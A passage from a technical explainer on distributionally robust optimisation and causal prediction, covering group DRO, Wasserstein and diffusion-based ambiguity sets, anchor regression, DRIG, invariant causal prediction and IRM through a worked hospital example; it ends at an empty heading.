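Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, address the problem by restricting the set to X-shifts. The worst case can then change how common each kind of patient is, but not how likely each kind is to be ill. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease that nothing in the records predicts, and a model classifies everyone as healthy. Ordinary CVaR with $\alpha=5\%$ averages the error over the worst 5% of cases, all of them ill patients, and so gives an error rate of 100%. The restricted version first averages the error over the possible outcomes for each kind of record. This average is 10% for every kind, so the worst-case error rate is also 10%.

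This average is hard to estimate because a hospital normally sees only one outcome for each patient. Duchi and colleagues therefore assume that similar records have similar expected losses. Their guarantee weakens as the number of inputs grows, although their experimental results were better than one would expect from the guarantee. The restriction also removes protection against Y|X-shifts, but Duchi and colleagues offer an extension that allows unrecorded factors to have a limited effect.

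### Groups chosen in advance

A developer who knows which groups matter can build the set from them. Group DRO, as Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, set it out, divides the training data into $m$ groups with distributions $P_1,\dots,P_m$ and allows every mixture of them. The risk of a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' risks, so it can never exceed the highest of them, and the problem becomes

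$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g=1,\dots,m}\;\mathbb{E}_{P_g}\big[\ell(X,Y;\theta)\big].$$

The worst-case distribution consists entirely of the worst group. If the hospital names kidney patients as a group, the set includes the specialist clinic but not a population of clerical errors. It also excludes unnamed groups and any change within a group.

Sagawa and colleagues ran one of their tests on Waterbirds, a dataset they made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so the background is a spurious feature. The two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so a KL ball would need a radius of about 4.45 nats to include a distribution containing only that group.

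The training algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At every step, it raises a group's weight according to that group's current loss, rescales the weights to add up to one, and updates the model, giving more influence to examples from groups with larger weights. This takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

On its own, group DRO often achieved little. A large network can fit every training image, which brings the loss close to zero in all groups and leaves no worst group to correct. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits where the task was to recognise blond hair, ordinary training and group DRO both scored 41.1% on the worst group in the test data. Sagawa and colleagues then added a much stronger penalty on large weights, so that the network could no longer fit every training image. Group DRO rose to 86.7% on the worst group, while ordinary training fell to 37.8% because it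 lost accuracy on the rare group first.

The next table shows each method's worst-group accuracy after tuning. Balanced sampling, a simpler alternative, draws equally often from every group. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the spurious feature is the presence of words such as "never".

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Balanced sampling | Group DRO |
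|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO reduced average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. On the two image datasets, balanced sampling achieved most of the same gain, using the same group labels but no worst-case optimisation. On MultiNLI, however, balanced sampling did worse than ordinary training because it overemphasised the rare group. Group DRO instead adjusts each group's weight according to how hard that group proves to be.

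These tests measure accuracy on groups that the developers defined in advance. They show that the method protects those groups, but not how it performs under shifts that the groups don't capture.

### Moving records to new places

A Wasserstein ball allows records to change as well as their weights. Kuhn and colleagues compare two distributions to two piles of sand. The Wasserstein distance is the lowest cost of reshaping one pile into the other, where the cost of moving a grain is its mass times the distance it travels:

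$$W(Q,P_0)=\min_{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\gamma}\big[c(z,z')\big].$$

Each $\gamma$ is a plan for moving probability mass, and $c(z,z')$ is the cost of turning record $z'$ into record $z$. A population that includes a group missing from the training data now lies at a finite distance. Suppose $c$ is the difference in age, and 10% of the adult records have to become 30 years younger to match a population that includes children. The distance is then $0.1\times30=3$ years. If changing a diagnosis has infinite cost, each moved record keeps the adult's diagnosis, which may be wrong for a child.

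A ball with a radius of 3 years also includes a population in which everyone is three years older, and one in which 5% of the patients are 60 years older, which would make some of them 140. Adversarial training limits how far each input may move, but this ball limits only the average movement, so in the worst case a few records can move very far.

How useful the results are depends on how well the distance reflects the differences that matter. Suppose the hospital also records blood potassium and measures the distance between two records by adding up the differences between their numbers. Raising a patient's potassium from 4 to 7 millimoles per litre, which can be fatal, then counts the same as making the patient three years older. Dividing each input by its usual spread stops the choice of units from affecting the distance, but it doesn't guarantee that records a short distance apart are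 medically similar. Images have a similar problem, because moving a photograph sideways by a few pixels can change most of its pixel values without changing anything a viewer cares about.

For training, the worst case separates into one search per record:

$$\sup_{W(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(z;\theta)]=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sup_{z}\big[\ell(z;\theta)-\lambda\,c(z,z_i)\big]\Big\},$$

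where $P_0$ stands for the $n$ training records. Each search looks for a changed record with a high loss and pays a price $\lambda$ for every unit of distance, which makes it adversarial training with a price in place of a fixed limit. If the loss can rise by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the worst-case risk is no more than the ordinary risk plus $\rho L$. Kuhn and colleagues report that this bound is exact for logistic regression and many other linear models. For these models, robust training amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on large weights.

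*DRO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library with 14 versions of distributionally robust optimisation and notes that only heuristic or approximate algorithms exist for neural networks and tree-based ensembles. A guarantee that assumes the exact worst case may therefore not apply to the trained model.

### Learning the set from data

Another option is to define the set of distributions with a generative model. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2025) uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into new examples that resemble its training data. The aim is a set that extends beyond the training data, contains only realistic distributions and is practical to search. The set contains every distribution that a diffusion model can generate while its error on the original data, called the score-matching loss,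 stays below a limit. Training alternates between adjusting the diffusion model to produce examples on which the predictor does badly and training the predictor on those examples. When the diffusion model's error exceeds the limit, the penalty for that error increases.

Apart from some approximation terms, the limit on the error bounds $\mathrm{KL}(P_0,Q)$ instead of the usual $\mathrm{KL}(Q,P_0)$. This allows $Q$ to include new records. If 80% of $Q$ matches the training data and 20% is new, the divergence is at most $\log(1/0.8)\approx0.22$ nats, whether the new part consists of records of children or nonsense. The method relies on the diffusion model to keep the new part realistic, so it assumes that what the model has learned still holds outside its training data. Swapping the distributions also penalises leaving training data out. The shift to kidney patients alone has a divergence of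 3.0 nats in the usual direction, but an infinite divergence in this one.

Wen and Yang tested the method on renewable-energy prediction with data from several electricity grids. The method's mean squared error, averaged over the shifted test sets, was 0.0163, compared with 0.0288 for KL-based DRO, 0.0342 for Wasserstein DRO and 0.0450 for an ordinary model. That is a large improvement, but on a single prediction task. Their convergence theorem assumes a smooth, bounded loss and guarantees only a locally optimal solution.

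### Choosing the radius

Much of the classical theory chooses the size of the ball to account for sampling error rather than a change in the distribution. A sample of $n$ records never matches the distribution it came from exactly. If the ball around the sample is large enough to contain that distribution, the worst-case risk in the ball is an upper bound on the risk under that distribution. For a Wasserstein ball, the necessary radius shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/\max(2,d)}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the data. In more than two dimensions this is $n^{-1/d}$, so with ten dimensions the hospital would need $2^{10}=1{,}024$ times as many records to halve the radius. Linear models and some other special cases allow a faster rate of $1/\sqrt n$.

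At either rate, the radius goes to zero as data accumulate. A hospital with unlimited records that followed this rule would end up using ordinary training, even if it were about to start treating the residents of a retirement community. The guarantee concerns sampling error, and more data from the old population do not make the new population more similar to it. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses a separate calibration sample to choose the radius, but that radius also goes to zero as the samples grow.

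Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, analyse what happens in deployment instead. They measure the excess risk, which is how much worse the trained model does under the deployment distribution $P_T$ than the best possible model would. For Wasserstein DRO with radius $\rho$, they prove that with high probability

$$\text{excess risk}\;\le\;L\min_{W(P,P_0)\le\rho}W(P,P_T)\;+\;\Lambda_\rho\;+\;(J_0-J_T)\;+\;\text{a term of order }\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}.$$

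The first term, the sensitivity to shift, depends on how far $P_T$ lies outside the ball, so a larger radius reduces it until it reaches zero. The penalty $\Lambda_\rho$ is how much the risk of the best model for the training distribution rises in the worst case within the ball, so it grows with the radius. $J_0$ and $J_T$ are the lowest risks that any model could achieve in training and in deployment, and they do not depend on the radius. The proof assumes bounded data and a bounded loss that changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance.

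The bound for ordinary training has $L\,W(P_0,P_T)$ in place of the first two terms. DRO improves on it only if the penalty grows more slowly than the sensitivity falls, which does not always happen. In an example by Li and colleagues, someone chooses a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and has a loss of $|1-xz|$. In training $z$ is always 1, so the best choice is $x=1$. If $z$ is 3 in deployment, the loss is 2. With a radius of 0.5, the sensitivity falls from 2 to 1.5 but the penalty rises from 0 to 0.5, so the total stays at 2. DRO chooses $x=1$ for every radius below 1, as ordinary training does.

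### Robust satisficing

Li and colleagues compare DRO with robust satisficing, a method that needs no radius. The developer instead sets an acceptable risk $\tau$, slightly above the lowest achievable on the training data, and looks for the model whose risk grows most slowly beyond it:

$$\min_{\theta,\,k\ge0}\;k\qquad\text{such that}\qquad R_P(\theta)\le\tau+k\,W(P,P_0)\quad\text{for every }P.$$

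If the developer accepts a loss of 0.6 in the example above, the method chooses $x=0.4$. The loss is then 0.2 when $z$ is 3, compared with 2 for ordinary training and DRO, but it is 0.6 instead of 0 when nothing changes. In general, the bound for robust satisficing replaces $L$ with the smaller number $k$, but the developer accepts extra training risk.

Which method has the better bound depends on what the developer knows about the shift. A developer who knows its size but not its direction can set the radius to that size, so that the ball contains the deployment distribution and the sensitivity term disappears. Robust satisficing would keep a sensitivity term of $k$ times the size and has about the same penalty. If the developer knows the direction but greatly underestimates the size, robust satisficing may do better, because the ball will be too small to reach the deployment distribution.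 If the estimate is right or too high, neither method always has the better bound.

Li and colleagues tested these predictions on a shop that must order two products before it knows the demand. Running out of the second product costs more than running out of the first. They allowed only shifts in average demand, because in this problem DRO with an unrestricted Wasserstein ball places the same order as ordinary training. When they fixed the size of the shift and drew 500 directions at random, DRO generally did better than robust satisficing, which did worse overall than ordinary training. DRO's advantage over ordinary training depended on the direction of the shift. DRO ordered more of the second product, which helped when demand for that product rose but could hurt when demand rose mainly for the first.

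In a larger test, planners had to stock ten stores knowing that demand would rise but not by how much. Robust satisficing cost less than DRO when their estimate of the increase was far too low. When the estimate was too high and stock was cheap, DRO's orders were so large that it cost more than ordinary training. When stock was more expensive, DRO's orders were more cautious, and it could cost less than robust satisficing.

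A developer may know neither the size nor the direction of the change. The retailer that Duan and colleagues studied had to wait a year to learn whether a new customer had left, so it could not have measured the change in customers' behaviour when it deployed the model. Li and colleagues point out that the training data alone give no principled way to set the radius or the acceptable risk. That information has to come from elsewhere, for example from knowing which mechanism will change.

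## Which interventions does a predictor based on causes survive, and at what cost?

A developer who knows which mechanism may change can choose inputs whose relation to the outcome does not depend on that mechanism. The usual choice is the outcome's direct causes. A causal predictor stays accurate however strongly someone intervenes on the other variables. However, it does not use the information in those variables, and it is not protected against changes in how the outcome itself arises.

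A small example shows both sides. A hospital wants to estimate the severity $Y$ of a patient's disease from the patient's age $X_1$ and a blood marker $X_2$, which rises as the disease gets worse:

$$Y=X_1+e,\qquad X_2=Y+h+a .$$

Age is scaled to have a standard normal distribution. The noise term $e$ stands for everything besides age that affects severity, and $h$ for natural variation in the marker. The two terms are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The intervention $a$ is the amount by which the laboratory's analyser reads too high. It is 0 in training but may differ at other hospitals. Age is a cause of severity, and the marker is an effect of it.

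### The invariance proposition

The outcome's equation is $Y=f_Y(X_{\mathrm{pa}},\varepsilon_Y)$, where $X_{\mathrm{pa}}$ are the direct causes (the "parents" of $Y$ in the diagram). Bühlmann assumes that $f_Y$ and the distribution of the noise $\varepsilon_Y$ are the same in every environment, and that the noise is always independent of the direct causes. The distribution of $Y$ given its direct causes is then the same in every environment, because only $f_Y$ and the noise determine it. In the example, a patient of age $x_1$ has severity $x_1+e$ whatever the analyser does.

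Each assumption can fail. A vaccine changes $f_Y$, and a more dangerous strain of the disease changes the distribution of the noise. Independence fails if an unrecorded factor affects both a cause and the outcome. For example, if poorer patients eat worse and get less treatment, diet is correlated with the noise, and a programme that improves everyone's diet will change the observed relation between diet and disease.

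To apply the proposition and get constant risk, the developer has to know which inputs are the causes, which is often hard to learn from data. Any cause missing from the records becomes part of the noise, so it must meet the conditions on noise. The noise must also have the same variance at every age, or the risk will be different in an older population even though the relation between causes and outcome is the same.

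The model must also fit the relation between the causes and the outcome. *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts* points out that the causal guarantee helps only if the developer can find the best predictor from the causes within the chosen class of models, using a reasonable amount of data. If severity rises with age along a curve and the hospital fits a straight line, the errors will depend on the patients' ages. Ages outside the training range are a further difficulty, because two flexible models can give the same predictions for every adult but different ones for children. Christiansen and colleagues show that a guarantee for such inputs needs a strong assumption about how the relation continues, such as that it extends in a straight line.

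### The price of ignoring the marker

Consider predictors of the form $X_1+w(X_2-X_1)$. The weight $w$ determines how far the prediction moves from the patient's age towards the marker. The prediction error is $(1-w)e-w(h+a)$, so the risk under squared loss is

$$R(w,a)=(1-w)^2+w^2(1+a^2).$$

The causal predictor has $w=0$ and a risk of 1 for every $a$. Ordinary training gives $w=0.5$, which has a risk of $0.5+0.25a^2$. The causal predictor does better only when $a^2$ exceeds 2, which means the analyser is wrong by more than 1.4 times the marker's natural standard deviation. When the analyser is accurate, the causal predictor has twice the risk of the ordinary one.

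If $a$ can be any size, every predictor with $w\ne0$ has unbounded worst-case risk, so the causal predictor has the lowest. Christiansen and colleagues prove more generally that, for linear models, the causal function is the only one that minimises the worst-case risk if the interventions can make the inputs vary without limit in every direction.

The same pattern appears in simulations with more variables. *Robust Optimization in Causal Models and G-Causal Normalizing Flows* (2025) compared a causal with a non-causal regression under many random linear interventions. As the interventions became stronger, the non-causal regression's worst-case error rose rapidly, while the causal regression's error remained stable.

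Interventions of limited strength can also make the causal predictor optimal. Suppose one hospital has a broken analyser that always returns 0. The marker contains no information there, so no predictor can have a risk below 1. The causal predictor has a risk of 1 everywhere, so it minimises the worst-case risk over any set of hospitals that includes this one, provided the outcome's equation is the same in all of them. The predictor from ordinary training has a risk of 1.25 at the hospital with the broken analyser and 0.5 wherever the analyser is accurate. Minimising the worst-case risk therefore doubles the risk at all the other hospitals to reduce it by a fifth at one. Christiansen and colleagues prove a general version of the optimality result, which also covers nonlinear models. It requires at least one intervention that makes the inputs independent of the hidden factors affecting the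 outcome.

Analysers are rarely wrong by an unlimited amount. If the hospital can assume that $a^2$ is at most $A$, the best weight and its worst-case risk are

$$w=\frac{1}{2+A},\qquad \max_{a^2\le A}R(w,a)=\frac{1+A}{2+A}.$$

| Largest $a^2$ planned for | Best $w$ | Risk when $a=0$ | Worst-case risk | Causal predictor is better once $a^2$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
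| 2 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 6 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.9 | 18 |
| No limit | 0 | 1 | 1 | – |

The last column shows what happens if the hospital underestimates the shift. A predictor designed for $A$ still beats the causal one until $a^2$ reaches $2+2A$, which is always more than twice the planned value. Christiansen and colleagues show more generally that a predictor that minimises the worst-case risk over a planned set of interventions on the inputs does at least as well as the causal predictor in the worst case, if all the real interventions belong to that set. It can do worse than the causal predictor under interventions outside the set.

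### Changes to the outcome's own mechanism

Now suppose the analyser is accurate but a vaccination campaign for older patients reverses the effect of age, so that $Y=-X_1+e$. The causal predictor's risk rises from 1 to 5. The predictor with $w=0.5$ has a risk of 1.5, because the marker still rises with severity. A predictor that used the marker alone ($w=1$) would have a risk of 1 both before and after the campaign, since its error is $-h$. For this kind of change, an effect of the outcome is a more stable input than a cause of the outcome.

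The causal predictor also does worse than ordinary training under a milder change. If a new strain makes the disease worse by $s$ at every age, the causal predictor's risk is $1+s^2$, compared with $0.5+0.25s^2$ for ordinary training, which is lower for every $s$. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar example in which the shift affects a hidden factor that influences both the input and the outcome. Predictions from the true causal effect had a higher error than ordinary least squares at every strength of the shift.

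### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler and colleagues designed anchor regression to protect against shifts of limited strength, using the differences between environments in the training data to determine their directions. It requires an anchor, a variable that none of the others influence, such as the laboratory that analysed a sample. For each environment $e$, the method separates the risk into the square of the mean error, $\mu_e^2$, and the variance of the errors around that mean, $\sigma_e^2$. If $p_e$ is the environment's share of the data, the method chooses the linear coefficients $b$ that solve

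$$\min_b\;\sum_e p_e\,\sigma_e^2(b)+\gamma\sum_e p_e\,\mu_e(b)^2 .$$

With $\gamma=1$ this is ordinary least squares on the pooled data. A larger $\gamma$ adds a penalty for errors that are systematically too high in some environments and too low in others.

Suppose half the hospital's records come from an analyser that reads one unit too high and half from one that reads one unit too low. The mean errors are $-w$ and $w$, so anchor regression minimises $(1-w)^2+w^2+\gamma w^2$. This equals the worst-case risk when $a^2$ is at most $\gamma$. Ordinary training on these records gives $w=1/3$, and anchor regression with $\gamma=8$ gives $w=0.1$. As $\gamma$ grows, the fitted predictor approaches the causal predictor.

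The general theorem assumes a linear structural causal model in which environment $e$ adds a fixed vector $\delta_e$ to the equations. For every linear predictor, the objective equals the highest risk over all new shifts $v$ in the set

$$C_\gamma=\Big\{v:\;vv^{\top}\preceq\gamma\sum_e p_e\,\delta_e\delta_e^{\top}\Big\}.$$

The symbol $\preceq$ means that, along any direction, the squared size of $v$ is at most $\gamma$ times the average squared size of the training shifts. The set is an ellipsoid whose width in each direction grows with $\sqrt\gamma$. If the training data contain no shift in some direction, the ellipsoid has zero width in that direction for every $\gamma$.

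The shifts may affect the outcome or hidden factors as well as the inputs. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) explains that allowing such shifts means giving up the ability to infer causal effects. Suppose the hospital's two groups of records differ in severity at a given age, with $s=1$ in one and $s=-1$ in the other, while the analyser is accurate for both. The objective becomes $(1+\gamma)(1-w)^2+w^2$, and the best weight is $(1+\gamma)/(2+\gamma)$. As $\gamma$ grows, this weight approaches 1, so the predictor comes to rely entirely on the marker. Anchor regression therefore approaches the causal predictor only when the training shifts affect the right variables.

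A non-causal predictor can have lower error than the causal one, even under a shift. In an example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, a hidden factor $H$ affects both the input $X$ and the outcome $Y$, with $X=A+H+\varepsilon_X$ and $Y=X+2H+\varepsilon_Y$. The anchor $A$ is 1 or $-1$ in training, and the other terms are independent with variance 1. The true causal coefficient is 1, and predicting with it gives a mean squared error of 5 however $X$ is shifted. If $A$ becomes 1.8, the error is about 4.66 for ordinary least squares and 4.29 for anchor regression with $\gamma=5$. The causal coefficient does better than both only for larger shifts.

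$\gamma$ has to reflect how much stronger future shifts might be than past ones. Bühlmann suggests choosing it in advance, or holding some environments out of training and testing on them. If all the variables are normally distributed, $\gamma$ also corresponds to a percentile. For example, setting it to 3.84 minimises the 95th percentile of the expected squared error across values of the anchor. This interpretation assumes that future environments are drawn from the same distribution as past ones, so it does not help a hospital prepare for an unprecedented fault.

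An average can also represent rare shifts poorly. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, gives an example where 90% of training records have a shift of one unit in the first input and 10% have a shift of three units in the second. The average squared shift is 0.9 for both inputs, so covering the rare shifts requires $\gamma=10$. The set of covered shifts is then a circle of radius 3, which includes three-unit shifts in the first input that never occur in the training data. Londschien replaces the average of the squared mean errors with their CVaR, the average over a chosen share of the worst cases. With a share of 10%, $\gamma=1$ is enough, and the set shrinks to a diamond whose corners are the training shifts.

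This penalty uses only the mean errors, so noisy data alone do not give an environment more weight, as they can in group DRO. The guarantee assumes that the noise in a shifted environment matches the average across the training data. An environment with unusually noisy data may therefore have a higher risk than the guaranteed level, even if its shift lies inside the set.

### DRIG and changes in spread

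Anchor regression uses only differences in the mean. Suppose one analyser is exact and the other has errors with mean 0 and variance 2. If each provides half the records, the mean prediction error is zero for both, so the penalty disappears and anchor regression gives $w=1/3$ for every $\gamma$.

Shen and colleagues developed distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG) to use such differences as well. DRIG compares the whole risk in each environment with the risk $R_0$ in a reference environment, such as the laboratory with the exact analyser:

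$$\min_b\;R_0(b)+\gamma\sum_e\omega_e\big[R_e(b)-R_0(b)\big].$$

The weights $\omega_e$ add up to one. In the example, the erratic analyser adds $2w^2$ to the risk, and half the weight is on its environment. The objective is therefore again $(1-w)^2+w^2+\gamma w^2$, and a larger $\gamma$ moves the predictor towards the causal one.

For a linear structural causal model, let $S_e$ be the matrix of average products of the noise terms in environment $e$, including any interventions. DRIG minimises the worst-case risk over all new noise vectors $v$ that satisfy

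$$\mathbb{E}[vv^{\top}]\preceq S_0+\gamma\sum_e\omega_e(S_e-S_0).$$

At $\gamma=0$ the set contains only disturbances no larger than those in the reference environment, and at $\gamma=1$ DRIG equals least squares on the pooled data with these weights. Values of $\gamma$ above 1 extend the set beyond the training shifts. Group DRO cannot do this, because its set contains only mixtures of the training environments. The theorem requires the noise in the reference environment to be no larger, in any direction, than in the other environments.

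The extra information in the variances can greatly increase the range of directions in which a method protects against shifts. Shen and colleagues show that with two environments, anchor regression protects only against shifts within a small subspace, however many variables there are. DRIG can protect against shifts in every direction if the second environment has interventions on all the variables, possibly including the outcome. In a simulated example where interventions affected both the input and the outcome, the causal predictor's error increased as the interventions grew stronger, and DRIG performed considerably better.

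Both theorems assume that the coefficients of the structural equations stay fixed, so neither covers the vaccination campaign that reverses the effect of age. They also apply only to linear predictors. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, point out that developers can train other kinds of model with DRIG's objective, but that the theorem does not cover those models. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* similarly adapts anchor regression to ensembles of decision trees. A hospital could reasonably try such methods, but it would need test results to show that they work.

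### Directions missing from the training data

If every training record comes from the same accurate analyser, the data may not even show whether the marker is a cause or an effect. When $e$ and $h$ are normally distributed, the records fit the following model equally well:

$$Y=0.5X_1+0.5X_2+u,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(u)=0.5 .$$

Here the marker is a cause, so an intervention that raises it by $a$ makes the disease worse by $0.5a$. The predictor with $w=0.5$ has a risk of 0.5 for every $a$, while the predictor based on age alone has a risk of $1+0.25a^2$. The better predictor for the same intervention therefore differs between the two models, and no number of additional records from this analyser would show which model is right.

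Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, work out the best that any method can do in this position. In their linear model, the training data identify the causal coefficients only along the directions in which the training environments shift. Suppose the unknown causal coefficient along a new direction can be anything between $-C$ and $C$. If a predictor gives that direction a coefficient $b$, a shift of size $d$ can add up to

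$$(C+|b|)^2\,d^2$$

to its risk. For large shifts the best choice is $b=0$, which means making no use of the new direction. The remaining term, $C^2d^2$, still grows without limit. No method can remove it without more data or a smaller $C$.

Anchor regression, like ordinary least squares, generally gives unseen directions a nonzero coefficient. Kostin and colleagues find that the worst-case risk of both methods then grows at a similar rate, faster than the best achievable rate. In their simulations, anchor regression kept its risk nearly constant as shifts in directions seen in training became stronger, but lost most of its advantage once shifts in unseen directions were added. Increasing $\gamma$ does not help, because it does not widen the set of shifts anchor regression protects against in those unseen directions.

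### Using causal knowledge to narrow a distance ball

Causal knowledge can also help a developer who would otherwise use DRO with a distance ball, because such a ball may have to include many impossible distributions to reach one plausible shift. In the hospital example, suppose the hospital expects its patients to become older by two standard deviations on average, with no other change. The KL divergence of this shift is $2^2/2=2$ nats. A KL ball of that radius also includes the shifts caused by an analyser that reads two units too high and by a strain that makes the disease two units worse at every age, because each has the same divergence.

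If all the variables are normal, the worst distribution in the ball for the predictor with $w=0.5$ raises the variance of $e$ from 1 to about 4 and gives $e$ and $h$ a correlation of about $-0.75$. The marker would then tend to read low in patients who are sicker than their age suggests. No change in the patients' ages could produce this. The worst-case risk of every linear predictor is about 6.9 times its ordinary risk, so DRO with this ball gives $w=0.5$, as ordinary training does. The worst-case risk of that predictor is about 3.5, while its risk under the expected shift would be 0.5.

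*Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts* avoids such distributions by combining the two kinds of set. The developer uses a causal diagram to name the variables $Z$ that may shift, and limits how far their distribution may move. Everything else continues to follow from $Z$ as it did in training:

$$Q=\nu(Z)\,P_0(\text{other variables}\mid Z),\qquad D\big(\nu(Z),P_0(Z)\big)\le\delta .$$

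Here $\nu$ is the new distribution of $Z$. If $Z$ is age, changing $\nu$ reweights all patients of the same age by the same factor, so it cannot put extra weight only on those with misleading marker readings. The predictor with $w=0.5$ has a risk of 0.5 at every age, so its worst-case risk is also 0.5. The hospital can keep using the marker. If it had prepared for arbitrary interventions on all the inputs, it would have chosen the causal predictor, which has a risk of 1.

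This guarantee holds only for shifts up to the limit $\delta$, whereas the causal predictor's guarantee covers shifts of any size. It also requires that the diagram include every common cause and that the variables that shift have no causes in the diagram. A change of analyser fails the second condition because the marker depends on the disease. Thams and colleagues' sets of altered mechanisms can cover such a change if the developer can describe how the mechanism might vary. Yang and colleagues add a second penalty to DRIG to protect against some changes in the mix of patients as well as the shifts DRIG already covers.

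A narrower set also gives less protection if the diagram is wrong. If the older patients arrive at the same time as a new analyser that reads three units too high, the predictor with $w=0.5$ has a risk of 2.75 rather than 0.5, while the causal predictor still has a risk of 1.

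## Can the stable causal relation be learned from data?

A causal predictor is useful only if the developer knows which inputs are causes. The developer can rarely learn this from a single source's records, just as records from one accurate analyser could not show whether the blood marker was a cause or an effect.

Even knowing the exact size of a causal effect may not be enough. Christiansen and colleagues give an example in which a hidden factor $H$ affects both an input $X$ and the outcome $Y$. Suppose $H$ is poverty, $X$ is a patient's diet, $Y$ is the severity of a disease and $A$ is the price of food:

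$$H=\sigma\varepsilon_H,\qquad X=\gamma A+\varepsilon_X+\frac{H}{\sigma},\qquad Y=\beta X+\varepsilon_Y+\frac{H}{\sigma}.$$

The scale $\sigma$ cancels out of the last two equations, so the training data look the same for every value of $\sigma$. Now suppose a food programme sets every patient's diet equal to $H$. Severity becomes $Y=(\beta+1/\sigma)X+\varepsilon_Y$, so the best coefficient for predicting it is $\beta+1$ if $\sigma=1$ and $\beta+0.1$ if $\sigma=10$. Even a hospital that knew $\beta$ exactly could not tell which coefficient to use. The causal coefficient $\beta$ at least has the same risk for every $\sigma$, while the risk of any other fixed coefficient can be arbitrarily high.

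### Testing every set of inputs

Data from several environments can rule out some of the candidate models. Invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced in 2016, relies on the fact that the outcome's relation to its direct causes is the same in every environment, as long as nothing changes the outcome's own equation. For every possible set of inputs, including the empty set, the method tests whether the distribution of the outcome given those inputs is the same in all environments, and discards the set if it differs. It then returns only the inputs that appear in every remaining set.

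Suppose two hospitals have unlimited data. The second may have an analyser that reads one unit too high, patients who are one standard deviation older, or both.

| How the hospitals differ | Sets that pass the test | Inputs returned |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | { }, {age}, {marker}, {age, marker} | None |
| Analyser only | { }, {age} | None |
| Patients' ages only | {age}, {age, marker} | Age |
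| Analyser and ages | {age} | Age |

The method never returns the marker, because the true set of causes, {age}, always passes. With limited data, a test can wrongly reject the true set. If that happens at most 5% of the time, the method has at most a 5% chance of returning any input that is not a cause.

This caution means the method often returns few inputs or none. When the hospitals differ only in their analysers, severity has the same overall distribution in both, so even the empty set passes and the method returns no inputs. A hospital that used only the returned inputs would predict the average severity for everyone, with a risk of 2 instead of the causal predictor's 1. Small samples have a similar effect, because weak tests let more sets pass, so an input is less likely to appear in all of them. If two causes are almost copies of each other, the method may return neither, because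 a set containing either one alone may pass.

The number of possible sets of inputs doubles with every added input, so 30 inputs give more than a billion sets. Images pose a more basic difficulty, because a single pixel is not a meaningful cause of anything. In telling cows from camels, the stable relation involves the animal's shape, which a network must first learn to extract from the pixels.

### Learning an invariant representation

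*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced a method for data of this kind, known as IRM. It learns a representation $\Phi$, which turns the raw input into features, and a predictor $w$ that uses those features. The same $w$ must be the best possible choice in every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\qquad\text{such that}\qquad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\;\text{ for every }e.$$

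If most cows in one country stand on grass and many in another stand in city streets, the best way to use the background differs between the two countries. A representation that includes the background should therefore fail the condition.

The constraint is hard to enforce, so the practical version of IRM tests only whether rescaling the predictions would help. It multiplies the output $f(x)$ by a number $w$ and penalises the squared slope of the risk at $w=1$:

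$$\min_f\;\sum_e\Big[R_e(f)+\lambda\Big(\frac{d}{dw}R_e(w f)\Big|_{w=1}\Big)^2\Big].$$

A slope of zero in every environment means that no environment would benefit from making all the predictions slightly larger or smaller.

The standard demonstration uses MNIST digits coloured red or green, which must be classified as low (0–4) or high (5–9), with some labels deliberately wrong. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella et al., 2021) reduces the problem to two binary inputs, shape and colour. In its first example, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time, while colour agrees 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. Ordinary training produces a predictor that uses colour, which is wrong 90% of the time if colour's agreement falls to 10%. IRM produces one that uses shape and is wrong 25% of the time. The practical version of IRM finds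 the same predictor in this example.

In their second example, shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, and colour agrees 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments. The table gives half the mean squared error of each predictor.

| Method | Training, colour agrees 80% | Training, colour agrees 75% | Test, colour agrees 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
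| IRM as defined | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The practical version does worse than ordinary training because the rescaling test is too weak. In this example, the slope of the risk varies linearly with how often colour agrees with the label, so a predictor with a slope of zero at two rates of agreement has a slope of zero at every rate, including the 10% in the test data. The full definition rejects this predictor because the average label among cases where shape and colour disagree differs between the environments. Kamath and colleagues prove that the practical version can still fail with infinitely many training environments.

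### How many environments are enough?

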